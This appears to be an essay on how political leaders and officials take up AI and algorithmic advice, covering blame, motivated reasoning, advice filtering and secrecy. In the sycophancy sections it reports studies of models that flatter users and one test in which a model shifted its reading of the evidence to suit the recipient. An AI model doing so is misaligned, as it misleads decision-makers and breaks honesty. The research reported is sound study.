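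Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability and automation that it is unclear whether the older findings apply to current systems. The aids in these experiments gave brief instructions. A language model can also write a page of reasons for its recommendation, and someone who expects to justify the decision could copy those reasons without checking them. Accountability might then improve justifications without reducing errors. To test this, researchers would have to plant errors in a language model's advice, make only some participants accountable, then count the errors each group caught and grade their explanations.

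### Who gets the blame when an algorithm is wrong

How accountability affects a leader's use of AI also depends on what the audience punishes. The legal scholar Harry Surden has argued that judges have an incentive to follow automated risk scores. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score, whereas a judge who follows the score can cite it as a justification.

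Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the American public would assign blame in this way. Participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then caused another accident and killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge had decided alone. In others, the judge had followed or overruled a recommendation from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge.

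In the first study, which combined two samples totaling 2,765 people, participants blamed the judge more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone. The increase was 9% of the length of the scale, or about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10. When the judge overruled the algorithm, the increase was 6%. The difference between following and overruling was not significant, nor was the difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it was wrong, but they did not blame the judge any less.

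In the second study, with 1,423 new participants, both increases were smaller and no longer significant. The increases in the first study may also have come partly from the wording, since the versions with advice differed in other ways from the version without it. The evidence that taking advice increases blame is therefore weak, but there is better evidence that it does not greatly reduce blame, because none of the three samples showed a large reduction.

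When the judge overruled the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. Members of a public inquiry probably trust experts more than most people do, so a minister who overrules a model could risk more blame from an inquiry than from the electorate. Some participants also seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had abdicated a duty to decide. In a statistical analysis, Ozer and colleagues attributed about 66% of the extra blame for following it to this view, but the extra blame was very small, and they caution that this part of the analysis is not very robust.

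The public may be more willing to let a minister defer to a flu model than to let a judge defer to a risk score. The experiment also tested only one type of mistake, releasing someone who should have gone to prison. In the vaccine case, buying too little could lead to deaths and buying too much would waste money, and the public might assign blame differently for the two mistakes.

### Using AI as cover or avoiding it

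Suppose a minister has to accept or reject a recommendation and cares only about avoiding blame. Let p be the chance, in the minister's view, that the recommendation is right. Let F be the blame for following it if it is wrong, and R the blame for rejecting it if it is right. The expected blame is (1 − p) × F for following the recommendation and p × R for rejecting it. Following is therefore safer when

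p > F ÷ (F + R)

If both mistakes bring equal blame, the threshold is 50%, and the minister follows any recommendation that is more likely right than wrong. If the minister can shift some of the blame for following bad advice to the AI, F is smaller than R. With F at 40 and R at 60, the threshold falls to 40%, and the minister would follow a recommendation with only a 45% chance of being right. If people see following the AI as abdicating responsibility, the figures might be reversed. The threshold would then rise to 60%, and the minister would reject a recommendation with a 55% chance of being right.

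The same motive can therefore produce either over-reliance or under-reliance. Ozer and colleagues' results suggest that F and R are about equal for American judges, at least in the eyes of the public. But leaders act on the blame they expect, and elites sometimes misjudge public opinion, as the paired experiments on foreign policy showed. Albright found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made Kentucky judges about 50% more likely to make a lenient bail decision in marginal cases. She suggests that the judges expected to be blamed less if they followed the recommendation, but the public may not have blamed them any less.

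The Kentucky result does not prove that judges wanted protection from blame, because the recommendation also gave them information, which they may have believed. It is just as hard to show that officials avoid algorithms for fear of blame. The Dutch civil servants who followed the algorithm less than the consultants did may have feared blame, or may have thought algorithms unreliable. A minister who feared blame might also never ask for an AI forecast, and researchers who studied only the forecasts that ministers received would miss this.

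To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show every participant the same recommendation but vary whether anyone else will learn of it. Participants who want protection from blame should follow it more often when it will appear in the record. Those who fear seeming to abdicate responsibility should follow it less often, or ask for less AI advice. If publicity makes no difference, participants are probably responding to the advice itself.

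The experiment would also need to record participants' judgements before they see the advice, as is usual, and include a comparison with a human expert, because ministers can use consultants to deflect blame too. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) notes that it is unclear whether knowing an adviser's accuracy affects reliance on algorithms and human advisers in the same way, particularly when accountability is high. A cheaper first step would be to ask former ministers how much blame they would have expected for each mistake, then ask journalists and inquiry members how much they would have assigned.

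## Allowing for political incentives

When ministers receive a recommendation, they consider votes, party unity, the survival of the coalition and whether the decision fits what they said last year, as well as blame. A laboratory score for accuracy doesn't account for any of these considerations.

### When refusing good advice is rational

Suppose the flu model recommends buying four million doses instead of two million, and is right that the extra two million would prevent 300 deaths. The government depends on a small coalition partner that has campaigned against waste since last year's unused vaccine made headlines. The minister sees a 20% chance that the partner would walk out over the purchase. The government would then fall, and with it a hospital bill that the minister expects to prevent 2,000 deaths. The expected cost of following the advice is

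0.20 × 2,000 = 400 deaths

so even a minister who cares only about saving lives should refuse. If the chance of a walkout were below 15%, the same minister should accept.

An experiment like the loan task would record this refusal as under-reliance, even though the minister believed every number in the forecast. The refusal can be rational without being admirable, since a minister who wanted only to stay in office could refuse for similar reasons. The 20% is also the minister's own guess, and it is easy to exaggerate.

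Infrastructure is a common real example. Mullin and Hansen argue in *Local News and the Electoral Incentive to Invest in Infrastructure* that voters see the cost of repairs before any benefit, which gives politicians a reason to spend less than they think right. In a survey experiment, telling US city and county officials about news coverage of infrastructure failures increased their support for investment. Presumably a higher water bill is easier to defend to voters who have read about burst pipes. An engineer's advice could therefore be equally sound in two towns but politically feasible in only one.

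These pressures also matter more in some countries than in others. Kenny and Geese (2025) asked 100 British and 79 German members of parliament whether they would act on their own strongly held views against their voters, their party or the consensus of independent experts. The Germans were much more willing to do so. These are only statements of intent, but they suggest that a result from one parliament may not hold in another.

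Researchers could separate political aims from poor judgement by asking participants what they expect to happen under each option and which option they would choose. A politician who accepts the forecast but refuses the recommendation probably has another aim. Misreading the forecast is an error of judgement, and there is good evidence that politicians make it when they dislike the results.

### How Danish councillors read the numbers

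Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey in November 2014, and 954 responded. The councillors read invented figures on how many people were satisfied with two schools or two road-maintenance suppliers, then said which had performed better. One had a satisfaction rate of 84% and the other 75%, but the councillors saw only raw numbers and had to work out the rates. (With 168 satisfied parents out of 200, for example, a school does better than one with 375 out of 500.)

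When the labels were "A" and "B", about three-quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. Other councillors saw the same figures labelled "public" and "private". Danish parties have argued for decades about which sector should run local services. An estimated 84% to 98% of councillors whose views the figures supported answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose views the figures contradicted most. This is motivated reasoning, or interpreting information in a way that supports a conclusion one already favours. A sample of ordinary Danes showed a similar pattern, and the difference between them and the councillors was not significant.

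In a further experiment, councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures, all favouring the same supplier. In one version, the gap in correct answers between councillors who liked the answer and those who didn't grew from 28 to 50 percentage points, mostly because those who liked it got better at finding it. The increase was not statistically significant when the public supplier was the better one, so it is safer to conclude that extra figures did not reduce the bias than that they made it worse.

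Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested a remedy using similar figures about care for the elderly. They told some participants in advance that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussion with someone who disagreed. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers at the two extremes of opinion.

| | Figures contradict their views | Figures support their views | Gap |
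|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Politicians, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Having to justify an answer made the public less biased and the politicians more biased. The improvement among the public fell just short of significance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two groups was significant. Someone who tested this remedy only on the public would therefore have wrongly expected it to make politicians less biased.

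The politicians were still making an effort. In a separate experiment with 718 councillors, those who had to justify their answer spent 21% longer reading the information. They may have used the time to prepare a defence, as Lerner and Tetlock would expect of people who have already taken a public position. When Christensen and Moynihan divided the councillors by experience, they found that having to justify an answer increased bias only among those who had served at least five years. Experienced councillors also tended to cite the figures when they liked them and local circumstances when they did not. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that politicians learn this habit in office.

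The two papers are less independent than they appear. Both describe surveys emailed to the same 2,445 councillors in November 2014, so they probably share most of their politicians. The councillors lost nothing by being wrong, and some may have treated a factual question as a chance to back their side.

### The experiment with 232 American officials

A more recent experiment had more hopeful results. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues at Michigan State University describe it in *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, a Good Authority article for general readers. They recruited 232 elected local officials in the United States, including mayors, council members and school board members. Each official read about two of four policies. Focused deterrence (a crime-reduction strategy) and stand-your-ground laws (on self-defence) tend to appeal to conservatives, while the other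 two, cash assistance and rent control, appeal more to liberals.

The researchers randomly assigned each official real evidence that was either strong, from several large studies, or weak, from one small study or an anecdote. For cash assistance, the strong evidence drew on reviews that found no link to reductions in work, and the weak evidence was a news story about one small programme in Alabama. Support rose by about one point on a seven-point scale among officials who saw strong evidence and barely changed among those who saw weak evidence.

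Ideology affected how officials rated the evidence on two of the four policies and made little difference on the others. Conservatives were less persuaded by strong evidence on cash assistance. On rent control, they were more likely than others to find weak evidence convincing, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong.

These comparisons rest on small numbers. If the researchers spread the policies evenly, about 58 officials saw strong evidence on each one. Good Authority's account gives no margins of error. The officials came from a contact list of more than 15,000 names, so those who took part may have been unusually interested in research. Still, the average effect is large, and *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result in Brazil, where mayors updated their beliefs after learning research findings.

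### Why the results differ

The Danish and American results may both be right, because the Danish experiments tested whether politicians read a table correctly, while the American one tested whether their support for a policy changed. Suppose strong evidence moves opponents of rent control from 2 to 3 on the seven-point scale and supporters from 5 to 6. Both groups have learned from it, but they disagree as much as before, and the opponents may still be more likely to misread the next table.

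The issues also differed. Danish councillors regularly vote on whether to contract out services, and many have a public record on the question, while an American school board member may never have taken a position on focused deterrence. A health minister probably resembles the Danish councillors on hospital funding and the American officials on flu forecasting.

Another possible reason is the strength of the evidence. A nine-point difference in satisfaction at two schools is a weak basis for changing one's mind about privatisation, and five such tables are not much stronger. The American officials read findings from whole bodies of research, and the conclusions were written in words, which are harder to misread than figures that require division. But politicians do not always recognise weak evidence. In three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors from six Western democracies, *Can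 Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* found that they gave less weight to unreliable evidence, but a majority still treated it as informative.

The labels may matter most. The Danish bias appeared only when the figures carried the words "public" and "private", which work much like party labels because the parties disagree about the two sectors. The American policies had political associations too, but the researchers presented the evidence on its merits. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, a study of citizens, suggests another reason to expect less from cabinets, where a rival may use the same evidence. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to give the same politicians strong and weak evidence on old and new issues, with and without a party's name attached.

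### Private answers and public positions

All these politicians answered researchers in confidence, while ministers take most of their positions in front of colleagues and voters. A councillor could answer in a survey that the private school did better and still vote against it.

Tromborg and Seeberg designed a field experiment that examines this problem in *Who Do Local Politicians Respond To?* Before Denmark's 2025 local elections, candidates filled in a voting advice application, an online questionnaire that shows voters which candidates agree with them. More than half of the Danish electorate uses it. Before candidates answered, the researchers told some of them, chosen at random, where their voters or their party stood on one of the questions. They also asked the same politicians the same questions in a confidential survey during the campaign.

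The confidential survey makes this a test of the other experiments. If 60% of candidates privately support contracting out care for the elderly but only 45% say so in the application, a confidential survey overstates the support they express publicly by 15 points. Researchers can also check whether each candidate gives the same answer in both, since the two percentages could be equal even if many candidates switched sides in each direction.

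The randomly assigned information helps to explain any difference. Suppose candidates who learn that their voters oppose contracting out become less likely to support it in the application. If their confidential answers, given afterwards, match those of candidates who learned nothing, they have probably changed only what they say in public. If their confidential answers also become less supportive, the news may have changed their minds. A finding about private opinion would then be a reasonable guide to public conduct on that issue.

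Tromborg and Seeberg's abstract describes the study's design but not its results, so it doesn't yet justify adjusting an estimate up or down. Even if candidates' first and later answers matched closely, some doubt about cabinets would remain, because candidates may repeat answers they remember to be consistent, and a position in an application is still easier to abandon than a vote.

Politicians seem to want evidence as well as polls. *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* reports a field experiment with more than 6,000 Danish candidates, who received an email offering a report that highlighted one of four types of information. About 27% opened the report when it highlighted statistics on a problem, and about the same share did when it highlighted public opinion. Opening a report does not show that a politician would act on it.

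### An adviser that tends to agree

A politician who dislikes an official's advice can ignore it or find another official, but either option takes time, and someone else will know about it. With an AI system, a leader can keep asking until it gives an answer they like. A model's tendency to flatter its users and support what they already think, which AI developers and researchers call sycophancy, makes this even easier.

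Even a model with no such tendency would allow it, because language models give varying answers to the same question. If each new conversation has a chance q of producing the answer the minister wants, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 20%, the minister has a 67% chance of getting at least one welcome answer in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the minister never rewords the question. A leading question would raise q. Asking again can be sensible if the first answer contained a mistake, but stopping only when the answer is welcome is a problem, especially if cabinet colleagues see only the last answer.

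Good recent evidence about single conversations is more reassuring than most researchers expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, gifts to strangers and support for public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without AI, after chatting with an ordinary model, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

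The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and slightly improved accuracy on questions with a right answer. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that AI would push the two sides further apart. The more sycophantic model brought people together less, but it did not detectably push them apart compared with no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even a flattering model supplies enough new information to outweigh the flattery.

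Other experiments give more cause for concern. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people read an AI's response to an invented personal dilemma, and in the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed them or did not. Participants told they were right became less willing to repair the relationship. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with a model instructed not to be sycophantic, so it does not show whether people would have done better without AI.

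*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule, using a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In Wason's version, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and often guess the rule is "even numbers going up by two". They test it with 8, 10, 12, which fits, and never learn that any rising numbers would work. The new experiment compared an unmodified chatbot with feedback that either confirmed or challenged a person's guess. Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence that AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs.

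The results may differ because the AI had more to add in some experiments than in others. In many of the 30 decisions, a model could point out something the participant had overlooked. In a personal quarrel it has only one side's account, and in Wason's task an example that fits the guess teaches the person very little. If this is right, a minister asking about flu admissions may learn something unwelcome, while one asking whether the finance minister is being unreasonable will probably be told "yes". None of these participants had already announced a decision in parliament, and none of the experiments tested what happens when people keep asking until they get the answer they want.

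A leader can also switch models. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on business scenarios, some with flawed instructions from a manager. Some models challenged the flawed assumptions and others accepted them. Newer versions may behave differently, but if models still vary this much, a minister whose plan is challenged by one model could switch to another that supports it.

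### An aide, a train and a speech

Consulting AI can also hurt a leader politically if people find out, whether or not the advice was good. In November 2026, the *Mail on Sunday* published a photograph of an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, using ChatGPT on a train while drinking prosecco. A fellow passenger took it on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *PM’s speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government*. Rowe's *No 10 insists PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* reports that the aide was asking for feedback on a speech for the Welsh Labour conference, and that the chatbot suggested how to make it "a little more emotive".

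Downing Street, the prime minister's office, replied that Burnham wrote most of his own speeches and that the aide had asked about a finished draft. The suggestions reportedly did not make it into the speech. Lee Anderson, chairman of the rival party Reform UK, still called the prime minister "AI Andy" and said the episode had exposed his man-of-the-people act as a sham. A few days later Burnham joked about it in parliament, attributing part of his opening answer to ChatGPT, according to LBC's *Andy Burnham cracks ChatGPT joke during PMQs after aide spotted using AI*.

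The case shows that opponents can use even minor AI help to attack a leader's authenticity, and that the leader's office may feel obliged to respond. Nobody claimed that the advice had done any harm, so this criticism differs from blame for following an algorithm that turned out to be wrong. A minister risks such an attack if a newspaper reports that their staff used AI. Participants in laboratory experiments do not run this risk, so they may be more willing to consult an AI.

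One case is not enough to estimate how much political damage AI use causes. The coverage included no evidence that Burnham lost support, and the prosecco may have been as embarrassing as the chatbot. Voters also expect a politician's speeches to be sincere, but they may not mind if a health minister uses AI to forecast flu. Researchers could measure the damage by showing voters the same speech and randomly telling each one that an aide had sought feedback from ChatGPT, a colleague or nobody.

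## Tracing advice through officials, secrecy and the cabinet

In most experiments, the person who reads the AI's answer also makes the decision. In a government these are usually different people, so an experiment may accurately predict how one of them responds to the advice without predicting what the government decides.

Advice passes from the analyst to the department, the private office, the minister and finally the cabinet. An official may use AI to write a draft, someone may use it to shorten the minister's papers, or the minister may ask a chatbot directly.

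| Where AI enters | Who reads the AI's own words | Who can correct them before the decision | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official's draft | The official | The department, the private office, the minister and colleagues | Forecasting with a chatbot; Dutch civil servants choosing a teacher |
| A summary for the minister | The minister, perhaps without knowing it | Whoever checks the summary | Politicians reading evidence; policymakers choosing between summaries |
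| The leader's own chatbot | The minister | Nobody, unless the minister mentions it | Executives forecasting a share price; persuasion and sycophancy experiments |

### An official's draft

An analyst who works out a forecast with a chatbot does much the same thing as the participants in the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues. But the participants' forecasts were final, while the analyst's goes on to doctors, accountants and a senior official, any of whom may change it. The trial is therefore evidence about the forecast in the first draft. To find out whether a better forecast still reaches the decision-maker, researchers would need a second group of participants to edit the drafts and a third to decide from the edited versions.

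Officials may also tell a chatbot who a draft is for, and this can change its assessment of the evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes some small tests of this by the German and Swiss campaign group. In one, a policy analyst asked a model to answer emails about AI regulation from two politicians' offices and to judge which side the evidence favoured. Both emails asked for an evidence-based answer. The office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, supported strong rules, and the model judged in its reply that the evidence favoured them. The office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, was worried about such rules, and the model judged in that reply that the evidence favoured caution. It gave medium confidence for both judgements.

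The politicians' names may not have caused the reversal on their own, because the two emails also described different concerns and the prompt included an instruction to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes sometimes had no such effect. Still, the tests suggest that a model could flatter an absent minister, who would then receive what looked like neutral advice from the department. The sycophancy experiments did not cover this problem, because in them the model flattered the person typing.

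AI may affect advice before anyone starts drafting it. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that British officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes. Stokel-Walker argues that once governments use such tools for important decisions, the method of filtering becomes part of the decision. If the tool puts an unusual objection under the wrong theme, the analyst may never read it.

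### A summary for the minister

Redbox, a tool built for British officials, could summarise documents and present information as a cabinet note. It had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, according to AlgorithmWatch, but by October the government was winding it down, partly because commercial products had become freely available to many departments.

A minister who reads a summary on paper cannot question it as a chatbot user can. The experiments closest to this situation therefore hardly involve AI. The Danish councillors read tables and the American local officials read research findings that somebody else had prepared. In the persuasion experiments, the AI lost its advantage over debaters when its replies were short and slow, so half a page of AI-written text may well sway a minister less than a conversation would.

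Several findings about officials depend on their knowing that AI was involved, but the minister may not know that AI wrote the summary. Dutch civil servants followed a score less when they read that an algorithm had produced it, and Italian policymakers disliked summaries made by AI alone. If nobody mentions the AI, the minister can't react in either way and will trust the summary as much as anything else from the department.

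### The leader's own chatbot

A minister who asks a chatbot directly is in nearly the same position as an experimental participant. The Institute for Government, in *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, expects this could help ministers challenge their officials constructively. It also warns that ministers could become too attached to superficial talking points, and that private offices would have less control over which information ministers see first. For example, the private office that held back the vaccine submission could not have stopped a minister from seeing a chatbot's answer.

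A minister who consulted a chatbot would still receive official advice afterwards, and most experiments leave this out. Participants usually give their final answer soon after reading the AI's advice, before any expert can disagree with it. A health minister might talk to a chatbot on Sunday evening and an epidemiologist on Monday morning. If the epidemiologist can easily correct a bad idea, the experiments overstate the chatbot's influence on the decision, but they may be about right if the minister is already attached to the idea by Monday.

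### What ministers have disclosed about their use

The best-known record is that of Peter Kyle, a former British technology secretary, whose ChatGPT prompts *New Scientist* obtained through a freedom of information request. AlgorithmWatch counts seven questions. He asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. The answer about businesses could have influenced a policy, but none of these questions asked the model to choose between options, the task many experiments test. The government later rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

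His successor, Liz Kendall, who became technology secretary in September 2025, has apparently used chatbots less. In June 2026, Tech.eu reported that the government, answering another request, said neither Kendall nor Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointments. A government spokesperson said AI tools did support the work the two ministers direct. AI could therefore reach them through an official's draft or summary even if they never open a chatbot at work.

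Both ministers use AI privately, and Narayan reportedly uses ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. Private use is hard to separate from official use, as AlgorithmWatch found when it asked for the prompts that three members of the German government had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in that role, but he has told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day using them, particularly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, and the chancellery had not answered when AlgorithmWatch published its account. AlgorithmWatch also studied the Swiss government but had only planned its requests there, so it has no evidence about Swiss ministers' prompts.

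The ministry's reply and Wildberger's interview can both be true if the ministry counts his thinking as private. But experiments on AI advice study that kind of thinking. A researcher who relied on official records would count him as not using AI.

Wildberger's description of how he works is more informative than the number of hours. He gives the chatbot unstructured thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects on the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. By the fifth round he no longer has a separate first judgement, so a researcher could not calculate how much weight he gave the advice. He might also struggle to say which ideas were his own.

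Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, told Stokel-Walker that he uses AI regularly and that it does not replace people. He has encouraged parliament to use it to check bills, after an AI tool made by a member of the public found an error that let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. It is less clear whether he consults AI before making his own decisions.

In Ireland, the available evidence concerns rules for officials. The Irish Times reported ministers' answers to parliamentary questions about AI in their departments. The finance department's interim strategy says officials should not use AI to generate ministerial speeches or memos for Government, which bring proposals to the cabinet. The transport department allows AI to write first drafts of some official documents, and the enterprise department allows it for research, initial drafts and supporting decisions. The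 public expenditure department lets officials use AI for initial background research but bars AI-generated material from cabinet memos.

Such rules can keep an AI's wording out of the cabinet papers without removing its influence. An official might ask a chatbot what other countries have done about flu vaccine, pick three options from its answer and write the whole memo themselves. The children's department requires staff to disclose AI-generated content, but the requirement probably wouldn't cover those three options.

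These cases show that at least two serving members of European governments regularly talk to AI themselves, so laboratory findings could already realistically apply to leaders' own use of chatbots. But we can't estimate from them how many ministers consult AI, because several concern technology ministers, who are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and others depend on what politicians chose to say in public.

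### What advisers tell a leader

Most leaders still learn more from people than from chatbots. Political scientists have studied advice from people most closely in American foreign policy, where declassified records show what advisers told presidents in private.

In crises between the Eisenhower and Carter presidencies, State Department officials talked more about an adversary's politics, such as whether its leader had domestic support, while Defence officials talked more about its military forces. State Department officials also expressed more uncertainty, partly because a government's resolve is harder to observe than its military forces. Words such as "possibility" made up 5.6% of what they said, compared with 5.0% for other agencies. Yet the civilians in the two departments did not consistently recommend different policies. Defence officials took the more aggressive position in 30% of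 the crises and State Department officials in 25%.

A leader who stops listening to one department therefore hears fewer doubts as well as fewer facts. President George W. Bush sidelined the State Department before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which arguably limited what he heard about the difficulties of governing the country afterwards. An AI summary could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The health department's accountants know the exact price of a dose, while its epidemiologists can only estimate a 70% chance of a severe season. If a summary states both figures with equal confidence, the minister will not learn which one is uncertain.

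Advisers' own views also influence decisions. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, by Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, analysed 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers used biographical information to estimate how hawkish, or inclined to favour force, each of 1,134 participants was. When hawkish advisers did more of the talking, presidents made more decisions involving conflict, from verbal threats to military action. The predicted number of such decisions more than tripled between the least and the most hawkish mix of advisers. The presidents' own hawkishness had no consistent effect, although eight presidents are too few to settle the question.

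Attendance at these meetings was not random, and a president who already wanted to use force might have invited more hawks. Jost and colleagues adjusted for the administration and the topics discussed, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

If AI advice works in the same way, its effect on a talkative adviser may matter more than its effect on the leader. An experiment on senior advisers could then be a better guide to a president's decisions than one would expect from a sample without presidents. An experiment on presidents, even if it were feasible, might miss much of the AI's influence.

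How much advisers matter probably depends on how well the leader can supervise them. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that the balance of experience between leaders and advisers affects decisions in war, partly through the leader's ability to monitor advisers. A health minister who used to be an epidemiologist would ask why a briefing left out the paragraph on the model's errors. A minister who had just moved from the transport department might not know to expect one. A chatbot could help the new minister by suggesting questions, or it could teach them enough vocabulary to feel more experienced than they are.

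### Whether a cabinet corrects its members

Cabinets decide as groups, and group discussion may not cancel out individual errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three experiments on three tendencies that can make conflict more likely: undervaluing an offer because a rival made it, assuming that a rival intended the harm it caused, and taking risks to avoid a loss. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that, at least for biases like these, applying psychological theories about individuals to groups may be less of a problem than some critics have argued.

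This makes experiments on individuals somewhat more useful as evidence about cabinets. It also suggests that a government shouldn't rely on cabinet discussion to remove a bias that most ministers share. Discussion is more likely to correct a mistake that only one person has made, such as misreading a table, because the others can point it out.

Errors from AI advice could affect one minister or the whole cabinet. If only one minister has consulted a chatbot, the others may challenge a strange claim, but if all of them have read the same AI summary, they will share its omissions. AlgorithmWatch raises a related concern that officials who ask chatbots similar questions may get similar answers, which their superiors may mistake for independent agreement.

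### Whether filtering removes errors or warnings

Officials may well improve AI advice before it reaches the minister. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were better than the AI at a task did better still with its help, and a department's specialists are often better than the AI at their tasks. The Institute for Government expects officials to spend more of their time correcting invented facts, adding unwritten knowledge and checking that a draft fits the elected government's values.

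But officials may also remove the stated uncertainty, as they did in the vaccine case. Each editor has a reason to cut the paragraph on the model's errors, since it is long and technical and does not change the recommendation. Drafts can also contain hidden choices. An AI draft that ranks the options by cost per dose has already assumed that cost matters more than, say, protecting care homes first. A fact-check could miss this assumption because every figure in the draft may be right. The Institute for Government warns that an official who doesn't question such assumptions will give the minister worse advice.

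Suppose the forecast is wrong and three officials handle it in turn, each with a 30% chance of catching the error and, separately, a 20% chance of cutting the warning. The error reaches the minister 34% of the time (0.7³), and the warning is still attached 51% of the time (0.8³). About half of the errors that get through, or 17% of all errors, therefore arrive without a warning. If the analyst had written directly to the minister, every error would have got through, but always with a warning.

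With these invented numbers, filtering is better unless an error without a warning does about five times as much harm as an error with one. If only the first official checks the data and the other two read an AI summary that repeats the error, the error gets through 70% of the time and the threshold falls from about five times to just under two. The case for filtering depends heavily on whether the officials check independently. The calculation also leaves out good forecasts that officials make worse.

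Experts can also deliberately preserve uncertainty. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes research on experts who used AI to show laypeople possible futures. Presenting the results directly made the future look so certain that people no longer saw a need for expert guidance, whereas using them selectively kept an appropriate level of uncertainty. A submission written by someone who understands the flu model may therefore give the minister a better sense of the risk than the model's output would.

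Reviewers can do this only if they know what to review. British guidance tells officials to validate AI outputs, but AlgorithmWatch notes that this assumes they can tell what the AI contributed. The Institute for Government also worries about the longer term. Junior officials have traditionally built expertise by gathering and summarising evidence, and AI now does much of this work. If they learn less as a result, an experiment on today's officials will overestimate how many errors their successors would catch.

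### What secrecy changes

Secrecy restricts which AI systems may receive the relevant facts. Officials generally cannot paste a classified report into a public chatbot, because the text would go to a company's computers. To use AI with classified material, a government needs a model on a network approved for that material. This model may be an older or differently configured version of the one researchers tested, and outsiders may be unable to find out.

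A prime minister who asks a public chatbot whether a neighbouring country is about to attack can mention only what is already public. If the most important evidence is an intercepted message, the answer may fit the public facts but not the actual situation. The prime minister then has to combine the chatbot's general answer with the intercept. Participants in an experiment do not face this task when they and the AI see the same loan application.

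Secrecy also limits who can check a claim. In the vaccine case, the department could phone a university epidemiologist, but an intelligence agency usually has to rely on its own cleared staff. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, examines how analysts should explain AI-enriched intelligence (intelligence that AI has helped to produce) to senior decision-makers. Digital Watch's *The Alan Turing Institute stresses AI’s vital role in UK national security* quotes two of the findings: decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when it agreed with non-AI sources that people could interpret, and their technical knowledge of AI varied greatly.

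Looking for a second source helps only if the sources are independent. An informant's report and an AI analysis may both depend on the same intercepted conversation, and they will then agree even if the speakers were lying. A health minister could ask where each claim came from, but a prime minister asking the same about intelligence may not get a full answer, because agencies conceal their sources to protect them. The finding is also about what makes decision-makers trust AI-enriched intelligence, not whether they trust it more when it is right.

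The study's recommendations would change what leaders are told. According to techUK (2024), it recommends standard wording for AI-related limitations and guidance on when analysts should disclose that they used AI. It also recommends that final assessments remain understandable to people without technical training, with more detail on a system's performance available on request. If analysts only had to disclose AI use above some threshold, leaders would sometimes not know about it, and findings about how people react to AI labels would not apply in those cases. Leaders would also need to know what performance details to ask for, which would favour the experienced ones.

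More recent work has focused on analysts. A report from an American national laboratory, PNNL's *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), discusses how systems built on large AI models could state their uncertainty so that analysts trust them by the right amount. Even a perfect solution would help only at the first step in passing advice to ministers, because an analyst's colleagues could still reduce "between 55% and 80%" to "likely".

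Finally, secrecy leaves fewer people to object. Suppose each person who reads a paper has a 10% chance of noticing a mistake and saying so. The chance that at least one reader objects is then 88% with 20 readers, but 34% with four. The four may be more expert than the 20, but each would need about a 41% chance of objecting to provide the same protection. Junior officials admitted to a small secret meeting may also be reluctant to contradict the prime minister.

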